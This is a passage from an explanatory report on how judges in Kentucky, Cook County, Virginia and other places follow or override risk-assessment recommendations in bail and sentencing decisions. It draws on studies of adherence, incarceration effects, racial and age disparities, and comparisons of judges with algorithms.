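The experiments are fairly realistic in their speed. Participants in the 2021 study took about 19 minutes for the whole task, including instructions and surveys, which leaves less than 40 seconds per case. That pace is much closer to that of a bail call than a sentencing hearing, so these results are a better guide to bail decisions than to sentencing.

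The missing features of a courtroom don't all bias the results in the same direction. Fear of blame should make a recommendation more influential in court than online, especially when a judge can use it as an excuse for leniency, while experience and local habit should make it less influential. We can't tell from the online results alone which of these matters more, so it would be unwise to assume that any effect would be the same size in court. The experiments are more useful for showing that an effect can occur without an audience, as when a score alone changed how people weighed risk.

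## How often judges follow recommendations, and why Kentucky's change faded

In a real court, judges receive recommendations for years and can reject any of them. Sceptics think recommendations therefore matter little in the end, and Kentucky is their best example. Judges there rejected the state's recommendation of lenient bail more often than they followed it, few extra people got out of jail, and more than half of the initial change disappeared within five years.

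### More lenient bail, but few extra releases

Megan Stevenson's 2018 study covers Kentucky's bail decisions for more than four years after House Bill 463 took effect, about twice as long as Albright's. She found a similar early jump in lenient bail, and she also counted how many people left jail within three days.

| Outcome in Kentucky | Before the law | After the law | Change (percentage points) |
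|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient bail, low-risk defendants | 35% | 57% | 22 |
| Lenient bail, moderate-risk defendants | 15% | 31% | 16 |
| Out of jail within three days, low- and moderate-risk defendants | 63% | 67% | 4 |
| Missed court dates | 7.6% | 9.6% | 2 |

For every 100 low- and moderate-risk defendants, judges granted lenient bail to 16 to 22 more people, but only 4 more were out within three days. Stevenson attributes this gap to lenient bail mostly replacing small sums of cash bail. For example, if a judge follows the recommendation for a defendant whose family would have paid $250 bail the next morning, the defendant goes home without paying but would have been out within three days either way. If the law didn't change anyone else's chance of release, at least three-quarters of the extra grants of lenient bail went to people who would have been out within three days anyway.

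The three-day measure misses some of the benefit, such as Ray avoiding a night in jail and his sister keeping her $250. But legislators who hoped to reduce the jail population got much less than they wanted. Stevenson and Doleac (2018), in the American Constitution Society's brief, calculate that the release rate, which rose by 4 percentage points, would have risen by 37 if judges had always followed the recommendation.

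Four extra releases per 100 can't easily explain the rise in missed court dates. If the rates in the table apply to low- and moderate-risk defendants, those four people would have had to miss court 41% to 50% of the time, depending on whether the rate covers everyone or only people who were released. That is nearly as high as the rate in New Mexico's highest risk category, about half. More likely, some people who would have been released anyway became less careful about returning to court once they had no money at stake. The shift from arrests to citations could also have contributed, since it left judges with more serious cases.

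### The return of money bail

The share of people released without having to post bail initially rose by 13 points, but more than half of that increase had disappeared by January 2016. Stevenson told The Intercept that "judges were going back to their prior ways."

Judges don't seem to have fully returned to their old rate of lenient bail. They had granted it in 32% of cases before the law, so losing a little more than half of the 13-point increase would leave the rate at about 38%. The Kentucky Center for Economic Policy's *Disparate Justice*, using 2018 data, found that nearly 60% of cases were subject to money bail, which leaves just over 40% for every other outcome, including detention without bail. These sources count cases differently, so the comparison is rough.

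The release rate fell back sooner than the use of lenient bail. Stevenson and Doleac report that within a couple of years it was lower than before the law. Judges abandoning the recommendation can't explain the whole drop, because Albright found that lenient bail was still well above its old level on average over the same two years. The shift to citations probably explains part of it, since those still booked into jail faced more serious charges on average, and people facing such charges are less likely to be released under any rule. Judges may also have set higher amounts when they required money bail.

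Sceptics say judges went back to money bail because administrators stopped pushing for change, which is plausible. Another possible reason is that Kentucky replaced its checklist with the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) in July 2013, so judges who had learned what "moderate" meant under the old tool had to learn it again. Albright's estimate is an average for the two years before that switch, and much of the decline Stevenson describes may have come later, so the two findings don't conflict.

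Cook County, Illinois, which includes Chicago, had a similar reversal without changing its tool. It began giving judges PSA scores and recommendations in July 2015. In September 2017 the chief judge ordered judges to prefer release without payment and to set any money bail at an amount the person could afford. The Civic Federation's *Observations of Cook County Felony Bond Court Hearings* (2022) reports that the share of defendants released without payment then rose from 26% to 57%, but was down to 28.5% by early 2022.

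Judges had been receiving recommendations for two years before the order, and South Side Weekly reported that judges followed them more closely after it. Much of the recommendations' influence seems to have come from the chief judge's backing, and that influence didn't last. This supports the sceptics' explanation for Kentucky, although the kinds of cases reaching judges may also have changed. By summer 2022, gun possession was the main charge in 45% of the hearings that Civic Federation observers watched, and judges usually required money for release in those cases.

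Kentucky later introduced a programme that automatically released people arrested on minor charges, without a judge's decision. Albright (2025), in *No Money Bail, No Problems?*, found that the programme cut total jail hours for people arrested on those charges by 43%. Missed court dates rose by 3.3 percentage points, and rearrests did not change significantly. The 43% isn't directly comparable with the small rise in releases after 2011, because the programme covered only minor cases. But it shows that, at least for these people, jail time could fall substantially once release no longer depended on a judge's agreement.

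### Low adherence and real influence

The median judge in Kentucky granted lenient bail to 37% of low- and moderate-risk defendants, according to Stevenson and Doleac. Since the law recommended lenient bail for all of them, that judge overrode the recommendation almost two-thirds of the time. Some judges followed it in more than 70% of cases, while others almost never did, so a defendant's chance of going home without paying depended heavily on which judge set bail.

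Judges outside Kentucky also vary a lot in how often they follow recommendations. In *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment*, Anwar, Engberg and colleagues (2024) found that when the tool recommended release, 15% of judges followed the recommendation less than 40% of the time, while 22% followed it more than 70% of the time. Kentucky's median judge would have been among the least compliant in that group. A judge's age, previous occupation and area helped predict adherence, but half of the variation was unrelated to any characteristic the researchers could observe.

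These figures look very different from the national survey that Esthappan reviews, in which 79% of judges said their decisions always or often matched the tool's recommendations. Judges may overstate how often they follow a tool.

Recommendations can have a large effect even if judges often depart from them, and almost none even if judges usually follow them. In the table below, Court A's figures are Albright's averages for low- and moderate-risk defendants in Kentucky, and Court B's are invented. Each court has 100 people recommended for lenient bail.

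| | Court A | Court B |
|---|---|---|
| Would get lenient bail without a recommendation | 31 | 85 |
| Get lenient bail with a recommendation | 46 | 87 |
| Adherence | 46% | 87% |
| Decisions changed | 15 | 2 |

Court A's judges override most recommendations, yet the recommendation changes more than seven times as many decisions there as in the other court. Of the 69 people in Court A who would otherwise have faced money bail, 15 avoid it, about one in five. This is how Albright can find a substantial effect in the same state where Stevenson and Doleac find that judges mostly followed their own judgment.

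The wide variation between judges is also compatible with Albright's idea that a recommendation protects judges from blame. In the earlier example, a judge who saw misconduct as 10 times as bad as a detention granted lenient bail to people with up to a 5% chance of misconduct, and the recommendation raised that limit to 10%. A stricter judge, who sees misconduct as 40 times as bad as a detention, starts with a limit of 1.25%, and the same protection from blame doubles it to 2.5%. Hardly anyone has a risk that low, so the stricter judge will still set money bail for nearly everyone, even though the recommendation makes a mistake half as bad for both judges.

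The adherence figures are consistent with recommendations influencing judges, but they show that the influence is limited. A legislature that assumes judges will follow its recommendation in every case, and budgets for a smaller jail population, will badly overestimate the drop.

### Adherence in other courts

The Civic Federation's volunteers watched 1,052 felony bond hearings in Cook County over eight weeks in summer 2022 and recorded the release conditions that pretrial staff recommended and those that judges ordered. Staff recommended pretrial supervision, which involves regular check-ins with an officer, for 308 people. Judges ordered it for 108 of them, or 35%. They ordered something stricter for another 107, including the sheriff's electronic monitoring for 76. For most of the rest, the volunteers heard no conditions, though they may have missed some.

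Judges especially favored electronic monitoring. Staff recommended it for 50 people and judges ordered it for 233, but only 24 people were in both groups. Staff recommended no conditions for 215 people, and in 150 of those cases the judge didn't state any. Judges followed recommendations for no conditions at twice the rate of recommendations for supervision, although those who didn't mention conditions may have been in a hurry rather than following the recommendation.

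Since Illinois abolished money bail in September 2023, judges there can detain someone before trial only if the prosecutor asks for it and proves that no release conditions would be enough. *Changing Landscapes* (Segal, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) reports on 167 detention hearings that volunteers watched in Chicago in May and June 2025. About 30% of the defendants had the lowest PSA scores and no earlier missed court dates. Judges detained 58.7% of this group, put 21.7% on electronic monitoring, and released the rest, about one in five, without it.

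These numbers come from about 50 people, and the group that published them had campaigned for the new law. The hearings are also a skewed sample, because they take place only when a prosecutor wants the person detained. If prosecutors ask to detain low scorers only when the alleged facts look bad, even judges who take the score seriously will detain a high share of them. Judges did detain low scorers less often than everyone else, whose detention rate works out to about four in five.

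The chief judge's office defended its judges in WTTW News' *Cook County Judges Often Detain Pretrial Defendants Deemed a Low Risk* (2026). It called the overall detention rate misleading as a test of the law, because the law sets no quota for detention or release and leaves judges discretion to deal with particular risks. That is a fair point about the overall rate but a weaker answer to the figures for low scorers, since judges were given the score to inform that discretion.

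Results from elsewhere are mixed. Copp, Casey and colleagues (2022) found little evidence that detention became shorter or release without payment more common after a large county in the south-eastern United States adopted a pretrial tool. This was largely because judges often replaced the recommended conditions with harsher ones, many of them financial.

New Jersey is the main counterexample. Its jail population fell sharply after a bail reform that included risk assessment. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that one reason is how judges are chosen, because New Jersey's governor appoints them and two successive governors supported the reform, while Kentucky's judges have to win elections. That may well matter, but New Jersey's law changed much of the bail system at once, and judges might have released many of the same people under the new law without the tool. We therefore can't tell from the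 fall in the jail population how often judges followed it.

### Following advice when it suits

Anwar and colleagues found that judges often departed from the tool's recommendations because they gave more weight than it did to factors such as criminal history and the grade of the charge. In Chicago, the volunteers repeatedly heard judges reason that an ankle monitor wouldn't stop someone from getting another gun. The PSA provides little information on that question, so a judge who is mainly concerned about the gun will see a low score as irrelevant.

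The same judge may also question the tool in one hearing and rely on it in the next, depending on how busy he is. Judge Brown told Esthappan that when he sees a high score, he looks for the reason behind it and decides whether he agrees. But when he has run into court unprepared, he opens the file and goes straight to the number.

Elections are one way to study the political motives that Esthappan's judges described. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) studied judges running in competitive partisan elections. Just before the vote, these judges became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants, but their release decisions returned to normal shortly afterwards.

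This fits the theory that judges fear blame for releasing someone against advice. A judge who ignores a recommendation to detain shortly before an election could face an attack advertisement over it. The defendants' risk had presumably not changed much, so better information is an unlikely explanation.

It's less clear that the recommendation itself was responsible. Stevenson and Doleac cite research showing that judges generally impose harsher sentences as re-election approaches. A judge who becomes harsher towards everyone will detain more high-risk people, and so will match more recommendations to detain, even without paying more attention to the recommendations. To tell the difference, we can look at defendants whom the tool recommended releasing. If judges became harsher towards them too, the election made judges stricter in general. If judges became harsher only towards the high-risk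 group, they were probably responding to the recommendation, or at least to the score behind it.

Prosecutors can apply similar pressure between elections. Segal and colleagues describe a policy that requires Cook County prosecutors to read out a scripted objection whenever a judge chooses electronic monitoring over detention. The objection has almost no legal effect, but it puts on record that the judge was warned. The judge can cite a low risk score in reply, though the Chicago figures suggest that judges don't often find that enough.

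Some judges ignore a tool completely, for more mundane reasons. In 2020, Pennsylvania told its courts to start consulting a risk tool at sentencing to identify people who could serve their sentences outside prison. For *Ghosting the Machine*, Pruss (2023) interviewed 23 criminal judges and other legal officials in the state. Judges called the tool "useless" and "a waste of time". Some didn't know that their courts were supposed to be using it, and one didn't know how the result would arrive.

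Most of the judges wanted more data when they sentenced people, and even enthusiasts for risk assessment dismissed this tool, so distrust of algorithms wasn't the main problem. After years of protest, the state's sentencing commission had stopped showing judges the risk scores, the tool's most controversial feature. Judges were only advised to order "additional information", usually a background report, for people whom the tool rated low or high risk. A report could take 60 days, and one judge refused to leave people in jail for another eight weeks "because some computer program said so". In many counties, the reports also contained little that a judge couldn't learn by talking to the defendant.

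Pennsylvania is a rare example of a court system that kept a recommendation and hid the score, and judges almost entirely ignored the recommendation. This is hardly a fair test of recommendations against scores, because judges were advised to order a report, not to choose a particular sentence. Following that advice also gave them no protection from blame for the sentence they then imposed. Still, the example shows that judges don't automatically follow an explicit recommendation. Pennsylvania's recommendation created extra work, whereas Kentucky's was backed by a statute and spared judges from having to give a reason.

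## Recommendations at sentencing

Pennsylvania's judges ignored a recommendation that only advised them to order a report. A recommendation about the punishment itself is more likely to change a sentence, and good evidence on this comes from two states. In Maryland, worksheet errors gave some judges the wrong recommended sentence. Virginia uses a ticked box to advise judges to keep a low-risk offender out of jail or prison. The recommendations affected sentences in both states, but Virginia's tool did not detectably reduce incarceration or crime.

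### Punishment as well as risk

Garrett and Monahan point out in *Judging Risk* that retribution has no place in a bail decision, because no court has yet convicted the defendant. Retribution arguably does have a place at sentencing. A common compromise is Norval Morris's theory of "limiting retributivism", in which what the offender deserves sets an upper limit on the punishment, and perhaps a lower one. Within those limits, the judge can consider the risk of reoffending.

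A sentencing judge can fully accept a risk score and still have a good reason not to act on it. For example, a defendant may be likely to steal again but not deserve prison for the current theft.

The judge may already have a recommendation, because many states have sentencing guidelines that turn the offence and the person's record into a suggested range. *The Effects of Voluntary and Presumptive Sentencing Guidelines*, an article in the *Texas Law Review*, presents evidence that state guidelines can shorten sentences and reduce differences between judges and between racial groups, even when judges are free to depart from them. In these states, a risk tool gives the judge a second piece of advice.

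### Wrong sums in Maryland

Judges' adherence to guidelines can't by itself show whether the guidelines influence them. To address this, *Sentencing Guidelines and Judicial Discretion* (Bushway, Owens and Piehl, 2012) used cases from Maryland's circuit courts in which the recommended sentence didn't match the facts on the worksheet, apparently because of a mistake.

Suppose two men commit much the same robbery and have the same record, so the guidelines should recommend five years for each. Someone adds up one man's worksheet wrongly, and his judge sees a recommendation of four years. If judges go only by the facts, such errors should not change the average sentence. If sentences are shorter where the recommendation is too low, the recommendation itself must be affecting them. This comparison works only if the errors are accidental. If a prosecutor who wanted a lenient sentence had deliberately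 lowered the total, the prosecutor's wishes could explain the shorter sentence.

Bushway and colleagues found that Maryland's sentencing recommendations affected judges' decisions in drug and violent cases, even though the state's guidelines are only advisory. In violent cases, judges readily followed recommendations that were mistakenly low but discounted those that were mistakenly high. They showed no such asymmetry for drug and property offences.

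The asymmetry fits the idea that recommendations protect judges from blame, since leniency is riskiest for a judge when the crime was violent. Another possible reason is that drug and property cases are simpler and more common, so judges know better what the right sentence is. That could explain why judges are less easily misled in those cases, but not why they accept mistakenly low recommendations more readily than mistakenly high ones in violent cases.

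The study is close to an ideal test of a recommendation's influence, because the recommendation changes while the facts of the case stay the same. It doesn't involve a risk score, so it can't show whether scores or recommendations matter more. The errors also had little effect on how long people were incarcerated, because parole boards counteracted much of the guidelines' remaining influence.

### Virginia's tick in a box

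Virginia has no such parole stage, because it abolished parole in 1994. The same reform lengthened sentences for violent crime, and *Assessing Risk*, an article in *Judicature*, describes fears that the cost would cause the prison system's fiscal "collapse". To free beds, the legislature set a goal of diverting a quarter of nonviolent offenders from prison or jail, and chose risk assessment as the method. After a pilot, the tool went into use statewide on 1 July 2002.

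*Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) describes how Virginia's sentencing tool works. The state's sentencing commission studied 1,500 nonviolent offenders to see what predicted a new felony conviction within three years. It then built a checklist that adds points for the person's age, sex, work, marital status, current offence and record. The tool covers people convicted of drug offences, theft or fraud who have no violent convictions and for whom the guidelines recommend jail or prison.

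The commission set the cut-off to pick out the 25% of offenders with the lowest risk. For anyone who scores below it, the front sheet has a tick beside "Recommended for Alternative Punishment", just under the guideline range. Judges have to look in the later pages for the exact score, which comes without any estimate of the person's chance of reoffending.

The tick is also more specific than Pennsylvania's advice, but it still leaves the judge some choice. If the guidelines recommend a jail term of up to 12 months, diversion means probation or another sentence outside jail. If they recommend prison, diversion can also mean a shorter stay in jail.

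Virginia judges can ignore a recommendation for diversion without giving a written reason, so it isn't a default of the kind Kentucky had. They must give a written reason for a sentence outside the guidelines, but when the tool recommends diversion, both diversion and an ordinary jail or prison term within the recommended range comply. About 80% of Virginia sentences complied with the guidelines, yet judges diverted only 44% of the people whom the tool recommended for diversion.

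Some judges may not have realised they could divert these people without giving a reason. The sentencing commission later proposed stating on the front sheet that a recommended diversion is not a departure from the guidelines, according to the Wilson Center for Science and Justice's *Virginia Sentencing Commission References Wilson Center Work, UVA Colleagues in Annual Report*.

### The response at the cut-off

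Stevenson and Doleac first compared people just below and just above the cut-off during the tool's first two years. Those just below it, who got the tick, were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. The two groups did not differ noticeably in age, race, sex, record or recommended sentence, so the people filling in the worksheets don't seem to have adjusted scores to get favoured defendants below the cut-off.

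In an appendix to a later version of the paper, Stevenson and Doleac (2023) estimate the difference in sentence length at 1.75 months, compared with an average sentence of just under 11 months. The estimate has a wide margin of error, from about five days to more than three months.

A one-point difference in score can't explain a gap this large, so the tick must have an effect. But the tick conveys both a label ("low risk") and a recommendation, and Virginia introduced the two together, so there is no way to separate their effects as Albright tried to do in Kentucky.

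Some of the response to the tick may come from prosecutors rather than judges, because the worksheet results are available during plea negotiations and may change what prosecutors offer. About nine in ten felony convictions in Virginia come from guilty pleas, many with a sentence that the prosecutor and defence have already agreed.

### Why incarceration didn't fall

Stevenson and Doleac found no change in the overall chance of incarceration or in the average sentence, even though judges partly followed the tool's recommendations of diversion, which should have kept some people out of jail. They used a difference-in-differences design, comparing people the tool covered with people it didn't, before and after July 2002. They had already reported in the American Constitution Society brief that the tool had little or no effect on Virginia's incarceration rate.

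The null result is fairly precise. Using almost 65,000 cases, Stevenson and Doleac later estimated that incarceration rose by 1 percentage point from a starting rate of 79%. The margin of error allows for a fall of less than one point. In their simulation, incarceration would have fallen by 19 points if judges had followed every recommendation and kept all low-risk people out of jail and prison, or by 7 points if judges had instead given those facing prison a year in jail.

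Incarceration stayed the same because judges became harsher towards people without the tick. Suppose 400 of 1,000 offenders get the tick. Judges diverted 44% of people with the tick and 16% of people without it, which comes to 176 and 96, or 272 in all. Diverting 38% and 20% of these groups without the tool would also have given 272. The 38% and 20% are invented, but something like this must have happened. Stevenson and Doleac estimate that sentences rose by about 10% for the fifth of offenders with the highest predicted scores and fell by about 7% for the fifth with the lowest.

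This is quite different from Kentucky, where people without a recommendation were treated much as before, probably because of what judges already knew. Kentucky's judges had been told who was rated "high" before the law changed, so the lack of a recommendation added little. In Virginia, the lack of a tick was the first official sign that someone wasn't among the safest offenders. That supports the view that tools inform judges, but it creates a problem for legislators who want a tool to reduce incarceration. A tool that identifies some people as low risk also identifies everyone else as riskier, and judges may act on both.

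### Advice to be harsher

Virginia's other sentencing tool, for sex offenders, came into use in July 2001 and could only recommend harsher punishment. It has three cut-offs, which raise the top of the recommended range by 50%, 100% and 300%. People just above the first cut-off were 6 percentage points more likely to be incarcerated than people just below it, and their sentences were about 34% longer.

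But Stevenson and Doleac found that after courts began using the tool, the overall chance of incarceration for people convicted of rape fell by 5 percentage points, and their sentences became about 24% shorter. Judges must have become much more lenient towards people whose scores were too low to raise the range.

Several judges told Stevenson and Doleac in interviews that a low score gives a judge political cover for leniency, and the two researchers prefer this explanation. They doubt that judges learned these offenders were less dangerous than they had thought, because the tool only ranks offenders and gives no rate of reoffending.

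This result seems to count against the idea that a recommendation is what protects judges, because nobody had recommended leniency for these offenders. If the explanation is right, a low score was enough protection. It may not be right, since sex offenders made up only about 3% of the felony cases and the evidence for the mechanism comes mostly from conversations. The result for rape also doesn't extend to every sex offence. Stevenson and Doleac report in *The Counterintuitive Consequences of Sex Offender Risk Assessment at Sentencing* that sentences for sexual assault rose sharply, possibly because, for that offence alone, Virginia also began using the risk score to calculate the recommended sentence.

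### Young defendants

Risk and desert conflict most clearly over age. Young people reoffend more often, so almost every risk tool gives youth a lot of weight. In Virginia's nonviolent tool, being under 30 added 13 points, while having been locked up five or more times as an adult added 9. But courts have long treated youth as a reason for mercy, because young people are more impulsive and may be less to blame.

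Virginia's judges kept to the tradition of leniency toward young people. Among people with the same score and recommended sentence, they diverted those under 23 more often than older people, by 6 to 7 percentage points, whether or not the form had a tick recommending diversion. In Stevenson and Doleac's later figures, young people's sentences were about 23% shorter than those of older people with the same score, recommended sentence and judge.

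The tool still made things worse for young people, though by much less than if judges had always followed it. Stevenson and Doleac simulated that scenario, in which everyone with a tick avoided jail and prison and everyone else received a sentence based only on their score and the guidelines.

| Relative change after the tool arrived | What happened | If judges had always followed the tool |
|---|---|---|
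| Incarceration, under-23s compared with older people | Up 4 percentage points | Up 15 percentage points |
| Sentence length, under-23s compared with older people | Up 12% | Up about 50% |
| Incarceration, Black people compared with white people | No detectable change | Up 3.7 percentage points |
| Sentence length, Black people compared with white people | No detectable change | Up about 8%, but not statistically significant |

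A different aim explains the judges' treatment of young people better than a failure to understand the tool does. If so, improving the forecast or displaying it more clearly wouldn't change much, because a more accurate tool would still rate young people as high risk. Stevenson and Doleac suspect that the same reluctance affects bail, where judges are supposed to consider only risk. If they are right, simulations like the one by Kleinberg and colleagues overstate how many of judges' decisions are mistakes.

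### Black and white defendants

The nonviolent tool doesn't use race, but it uses prior incarceration, employment and marital status, which contribute to higher scores for Black defendants. Among people facing prison with the same recommended sentence, the tool classified white defendants as low risk 11 percentage points more often than Black defendants.

That didn't detectably increase racial disparities across the state. Judges were already sentencing Black defendants more harshly before they had the tool, so its recommendations may not have added much to the disparity. The estimate is imprecise, though, and Stevenson and Doleac can't rule out that sentences for Black defendants became 12% longer relative to those for white defendants.

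Results were worse for Black defendants in the courts that used the tool most. Stevenson and Doleac estimated the jump at the cut-off separately for each judge and looked at the half of judges with the bigger jumps. In their courts, the tool's introduction raised Black defendants' chance of incarceration by about 4 percentage points relative to white defendants, and their relative sentence length by about 17%. Part of this came from the scores, and the rest came from judges making exceptions more often for white defendants with high scores than for Black defendants with similar ones.

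These figures are a reason for concern, but they are not firm. The incarceration result is of borderline statistical significance, and some judges will be in the "most responsive" half because of chance differences among a few defendants near the cut-off. Judges who rely on the tool may also differ from their colleagues in other ways. But disparities between defendants with the same score are not limited to those courts. In Stevenson and Doleac's later statewide figures, Black defendants received sentences about an eighth longer than others with the same score, recommended sentence and judge.

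### No fall in reoffending

Stevenson and Doleac found no reliable sign of a reduction in crime, although replacing low-risk prisoners with high-risk ones should prevent some crime even if the total number of people incarcerated stays the same. Their main estimate is that the share of people with a new felony conviction within three years rose by about 1 percentage point. Their later estimate is a rise of 0.8 points, on a base of 19%, with a margin of error from a fall of 0.2 points to a rise of 1.8. The published article (Stevenson and Doleac 2024) again reports no detectable gain in public safety.

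The judges' leniency towards young people explains some of this, because it spared many of the people most likely to reoffend. Stevenson and Doleac found no sign of another possible explanation, that incarceration makes people more likely to commit crimes later and so cancels out the benefit of locking up riskier people. People just above the cut-off were 8 percentage points less likely than people just below it to face a new felony charge within three years. That difference seems too large to take literally, since only about 6 more in every 100 of them had been locked up, although longer sentences could explain some of it.

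The tool also isn't very accurate. If you pick one person who went on to reoffend and one who didn't, the first has the higher score 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Stevenson and Doleac built their own tool with more data and a more flexible algorithm, but its accuracy on the same measure was only 59%. So a more sophisticated tool would hardly have helped, at least for this fairly similar group of nonviolent offenders.

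### A response that faded

The gap between people just above and just below the cut-off was largest in the first two years. It was smaller in the next period that Stevenson and Doleac examined, and in most later periods it was too small to distinguish from zero. The share of low-risk people whom judges diverted also gradually fell, from 45–50% in the early years to 35–40% later.

In July 2004 the commission raised the cut-off by three points, so part of the decline could have come from a slightly riskier group getting the recommendation. Stevenson and Doleac say the change affected few people, so it probably isn't the main reason. They suggest that the tool was new at first and came with training and reminders, or that judges tried it and didn't find it useful.

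This fits the sceptics' prediction better than Kentucky does, because Virginia kept the same tool until 2013 and the response faded anyway.

### What judges think, and where they can send people

*Judging Risk* reports that in 2016 the tool rated 46% of eligible offenders as low risk, and judges gave 42% of those offenders an alternative sentence. That rate varied greatly between judges and the state's judicial circuits.

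For *Judicial Appraisals of Risk Assessment in Sentencing*, Monahan, Metz and Garrett sent a survey to all 161 of Virginia's circuit judges, according to the Wilson Center for Science and Justice. A strong majority agreed that the risk of reoffending should count when they sentence eligible offenders. But only half always or almost always considered the risk assessment tool's result, and 38% said they relied mainly on their own experience. One judge paid very little attention to the worksheets and likened using them to visiting a psychic.

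Some of the low adherence came from judges' unfamiliarity with the tool. They had received almost no training on it, and *Risk and Resources* (Metz, Monahan and colleagues, 2019) found that some didn't know what it did or what evidence supported it.

Most judges in the survey also opposed having to give a written reason for denying an alternative sentence to someone the tool rated low risk, which suggests they expected such a rule to limit them.

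The main competing explanation is that judges lacked adequate alternatives to prison. A strong majority of judges told Monahan and colleagues that the alternatives in their area were inadequate at best. Stevenson and Doleac cite research by Garrett and colleagues, who found that judges diverted low-risk offenders more often where alternatives such as mental health treatment were available. Treatment places are unevenly spread, so their availability could explain part of the variation between circuits. This correlation may not be causal, because areas that pay for more treatment may also have judges who are more willing to divert offenders.

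A shortage of treatment places can't fully explain why judges don't always follow the recommendation. It wouldn't obviously lead them to divert a 22-year-old more readily than a 40-year-old with the same score. Diversion in Virginia can also mean ordinary probation, or a few months in jail instead of prison, and neither requires a treatment place. But many nonviolent offenders are in court because of drugs, and a judge may be unwilling to put someone with an addiction on probation without treatment. For those people, funding more treatment would probably raise adherence more than rewording the recommendation would.

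## Whether overrides improve on the recommendation

Judges in Virginia, Kentucky and Cook County often reject the recommendations they receive, which is a problem only if the recommendations are better than the judges' own judgment. A judge may have relevant information that the tool doesn't include. For example, none of the twelve questions on Kentucky's checklist covers whether a defendant's sister will drive him to court. But a judge may also be rushed, biased or influenced by recent headlines, and courts adopted risk tools partly to reduce the resulting mistakes.

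One careful study found that most judges in a large city did worse than the algorithm they were overriding. Another found that in Dane County, Wisconsin, the tool would have done worse than the judge if it had decided alone. These results conflict less than they appear to, because the studies used different tests to compare judges with the tool.

### Comparing judge and algorithm at the same release rate

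*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines 37,855 bail cases that 62 judges decided in a mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. Judges receive a report that scores each defendant from 1 to 6 on the risk of missing court and, separately, on the risk of a new arrest. The tool recommends detention for anyone who scores 6 for a new arrest, about 16% of defendants, and release for everyone else. Judges usually decide from the report before the hearing, which tends to last less than five minutes.

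Among people the tool recommended for release, 12% stayed in jail. Among those it recommended for detention, 54% were released. In every 100 cases, about 10 people were jailed and 9 released against its recommendation. The judges therefore released nearly as many people as the tool recommended, although they departed from it in about 19 of those cases.

A judge can override a recommendation because she wants to release more or fewer people, or because she thinks the tool has ranked this defendant wrongly. Only the second kind of override tests her ability to predict. Angelova and colleagues therefore compare each judge with a version of the algorithm that releases the same share of defendants, starting with those who have the lowest risk scores. If the people she releases get into less trouble than the people the algorithm would have released, her overrides have improved on its ranking.

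The algorithm would have released some people whom the judge jailed, so the researchers have to estimate how those people would have behaved. They do this by comparing judges, since chance largely determines which judge a defendant gets. The method has four steps:

1. They take everyone with a score below some cut-off. For each judge, they work out what share of this group the judge released and how many of those released committed pretrial misconduct.
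2. They plot the judges on a graph and draw a line through the points, which shows how misconduct changes as judges release more of the group.
3. They extend the line to 100%. Its value there estimates the misconduct rate if everyone below the cut-off went free, as they would under the algorithm.
4. They repeat this for other cut-offs until they have an estimate to match each judge's release rate, and compare it with the judge's actual misconduct rate.

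Suppose Judge Ortiz, an invented judge, releases 80% of her defendants, and 17% of those commit misconduct. The algorithm would have released the 80% with the lowest scores. Three other judges have these records for that low-scoring group:

| | Share of the group released | Misconduct among those released |
|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 80% | 13.0% |
| Judge B | 90% | 13.5% |
| Judge C | 96% | 13.8% |
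| Line extended to full release | 100% | 14.0% |

Judge Ortiz releases 800 of 1,000 defendants, and 17% of those released commit misconduct. If she had used the algorithm's scores to release the same number, the rate would have been 14%, or 24 fewer defendants. A colleague who also released 80% but had a misconduct rate of 12% would do 2 points better than the algorithm.

### Most judges did worse than the algorithm

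After correcting for chance variation in each judge's record, Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better. The misconduct rate among people the judges released was 15.9%, on average 2.4 percentage points higher than it would have been under the algorithm. A judge who did worse than the algorithm overall can still have made many good overrides, so the estimate doesn't mean that 90% of overrides were mistakes.

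The judges did respond to the tool, since the release rate falls by nearly 14 points at the cut-off where the recommendation changes from release to detention. As in Kentucky, though, the score on the judge's report also changes there, from 5 to 6, so the fall combines the effects of the score and the recommendation.

These results fit poorly with the theory that judges have something to lose by disagreeing with a recommendation, which predicts that their overrides will turn out well. The theory could still be right if judges overestimate how much they know, but it would then no longer imply that judges who override know something useful.

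The law in this city allows judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, but they may care much more about preventing a violent crime than a missed court date. Angelova and colleagues therefore weighted each kind of misconduct by its estimated cost to society, and 91% of judges still did worse than the city's simple points system. Replacing that system with a modern machine-learning model raised the share to 95%.

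### What the estimate assumes about people in jail

The study estimates that 69% of the judges would have done better by choosing at random whom to release. This finding is much less certain than the comparison with the algorithm, because its margin of error runs from about 42% to 97% and it depends on an estimate that 14.7% of all defendants would commit misconduct if judges released everyone.

The 14.7% estimate is lower than the 15.9% rate among the people judges released. Since 83% of defendants got out, the two figures imply that only about 9% of the people in jail would have committed misconduct if released, so judges would have been jailing safer people than they released. But the 14.7% estimate has a margin of error of about 2 points either way. At the top of that range, about 20% of the people in jail would have committed misconduct, which would mean judges had some ability to identify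 risk.

The 9% figure is plausible because many of these decisions involved money bail. The study counts people who paid bail as released and people who couldn't pay as detained. When a judge sets bail at $5,000, release depends on the defendant's savings, and people without savings aren't necessarily the ones who will miss court.

The finding that most judges did worse than the algorithm holds up better. In one check, the researchers extended each line only as far as the most lenient judge's release rate and allowed for every possibility beyond that. Even then, at least 87% of judges did worse than the algorithm. Without the lines, the share could be anywhere from 0% to 98%, depending on whether all or none of the jailed defendants would have behaved if released. The result therefore depends on the lines being roughly right up to the most lenient judge's release rate, but not beyond it.

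### What the better judges did differently

To find out what distinguishes better judges, Angelova and colleagues split the 62 judges into two groups. Their "high-skill" group includes every judge with less than a 90% probability of doing worse than the algorithm, so it probably includes some who did worse. As a group, these judges had a misconduct rate 1.5 points below the algorithm's, while the other judges' rate was 3.5 points above it. Judges who did well in the first half of their cases also tended to do well in the second.

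The better judges and the others overrode the tool about equally often, and their release rates fell by almost the same amount at the cut-off, so following the tool more closely does not explain the better judges' success. Both groups also gave similar weight to the facts the algorithm uses. Experience, sex, race and political party made no detectable difference, but former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group.

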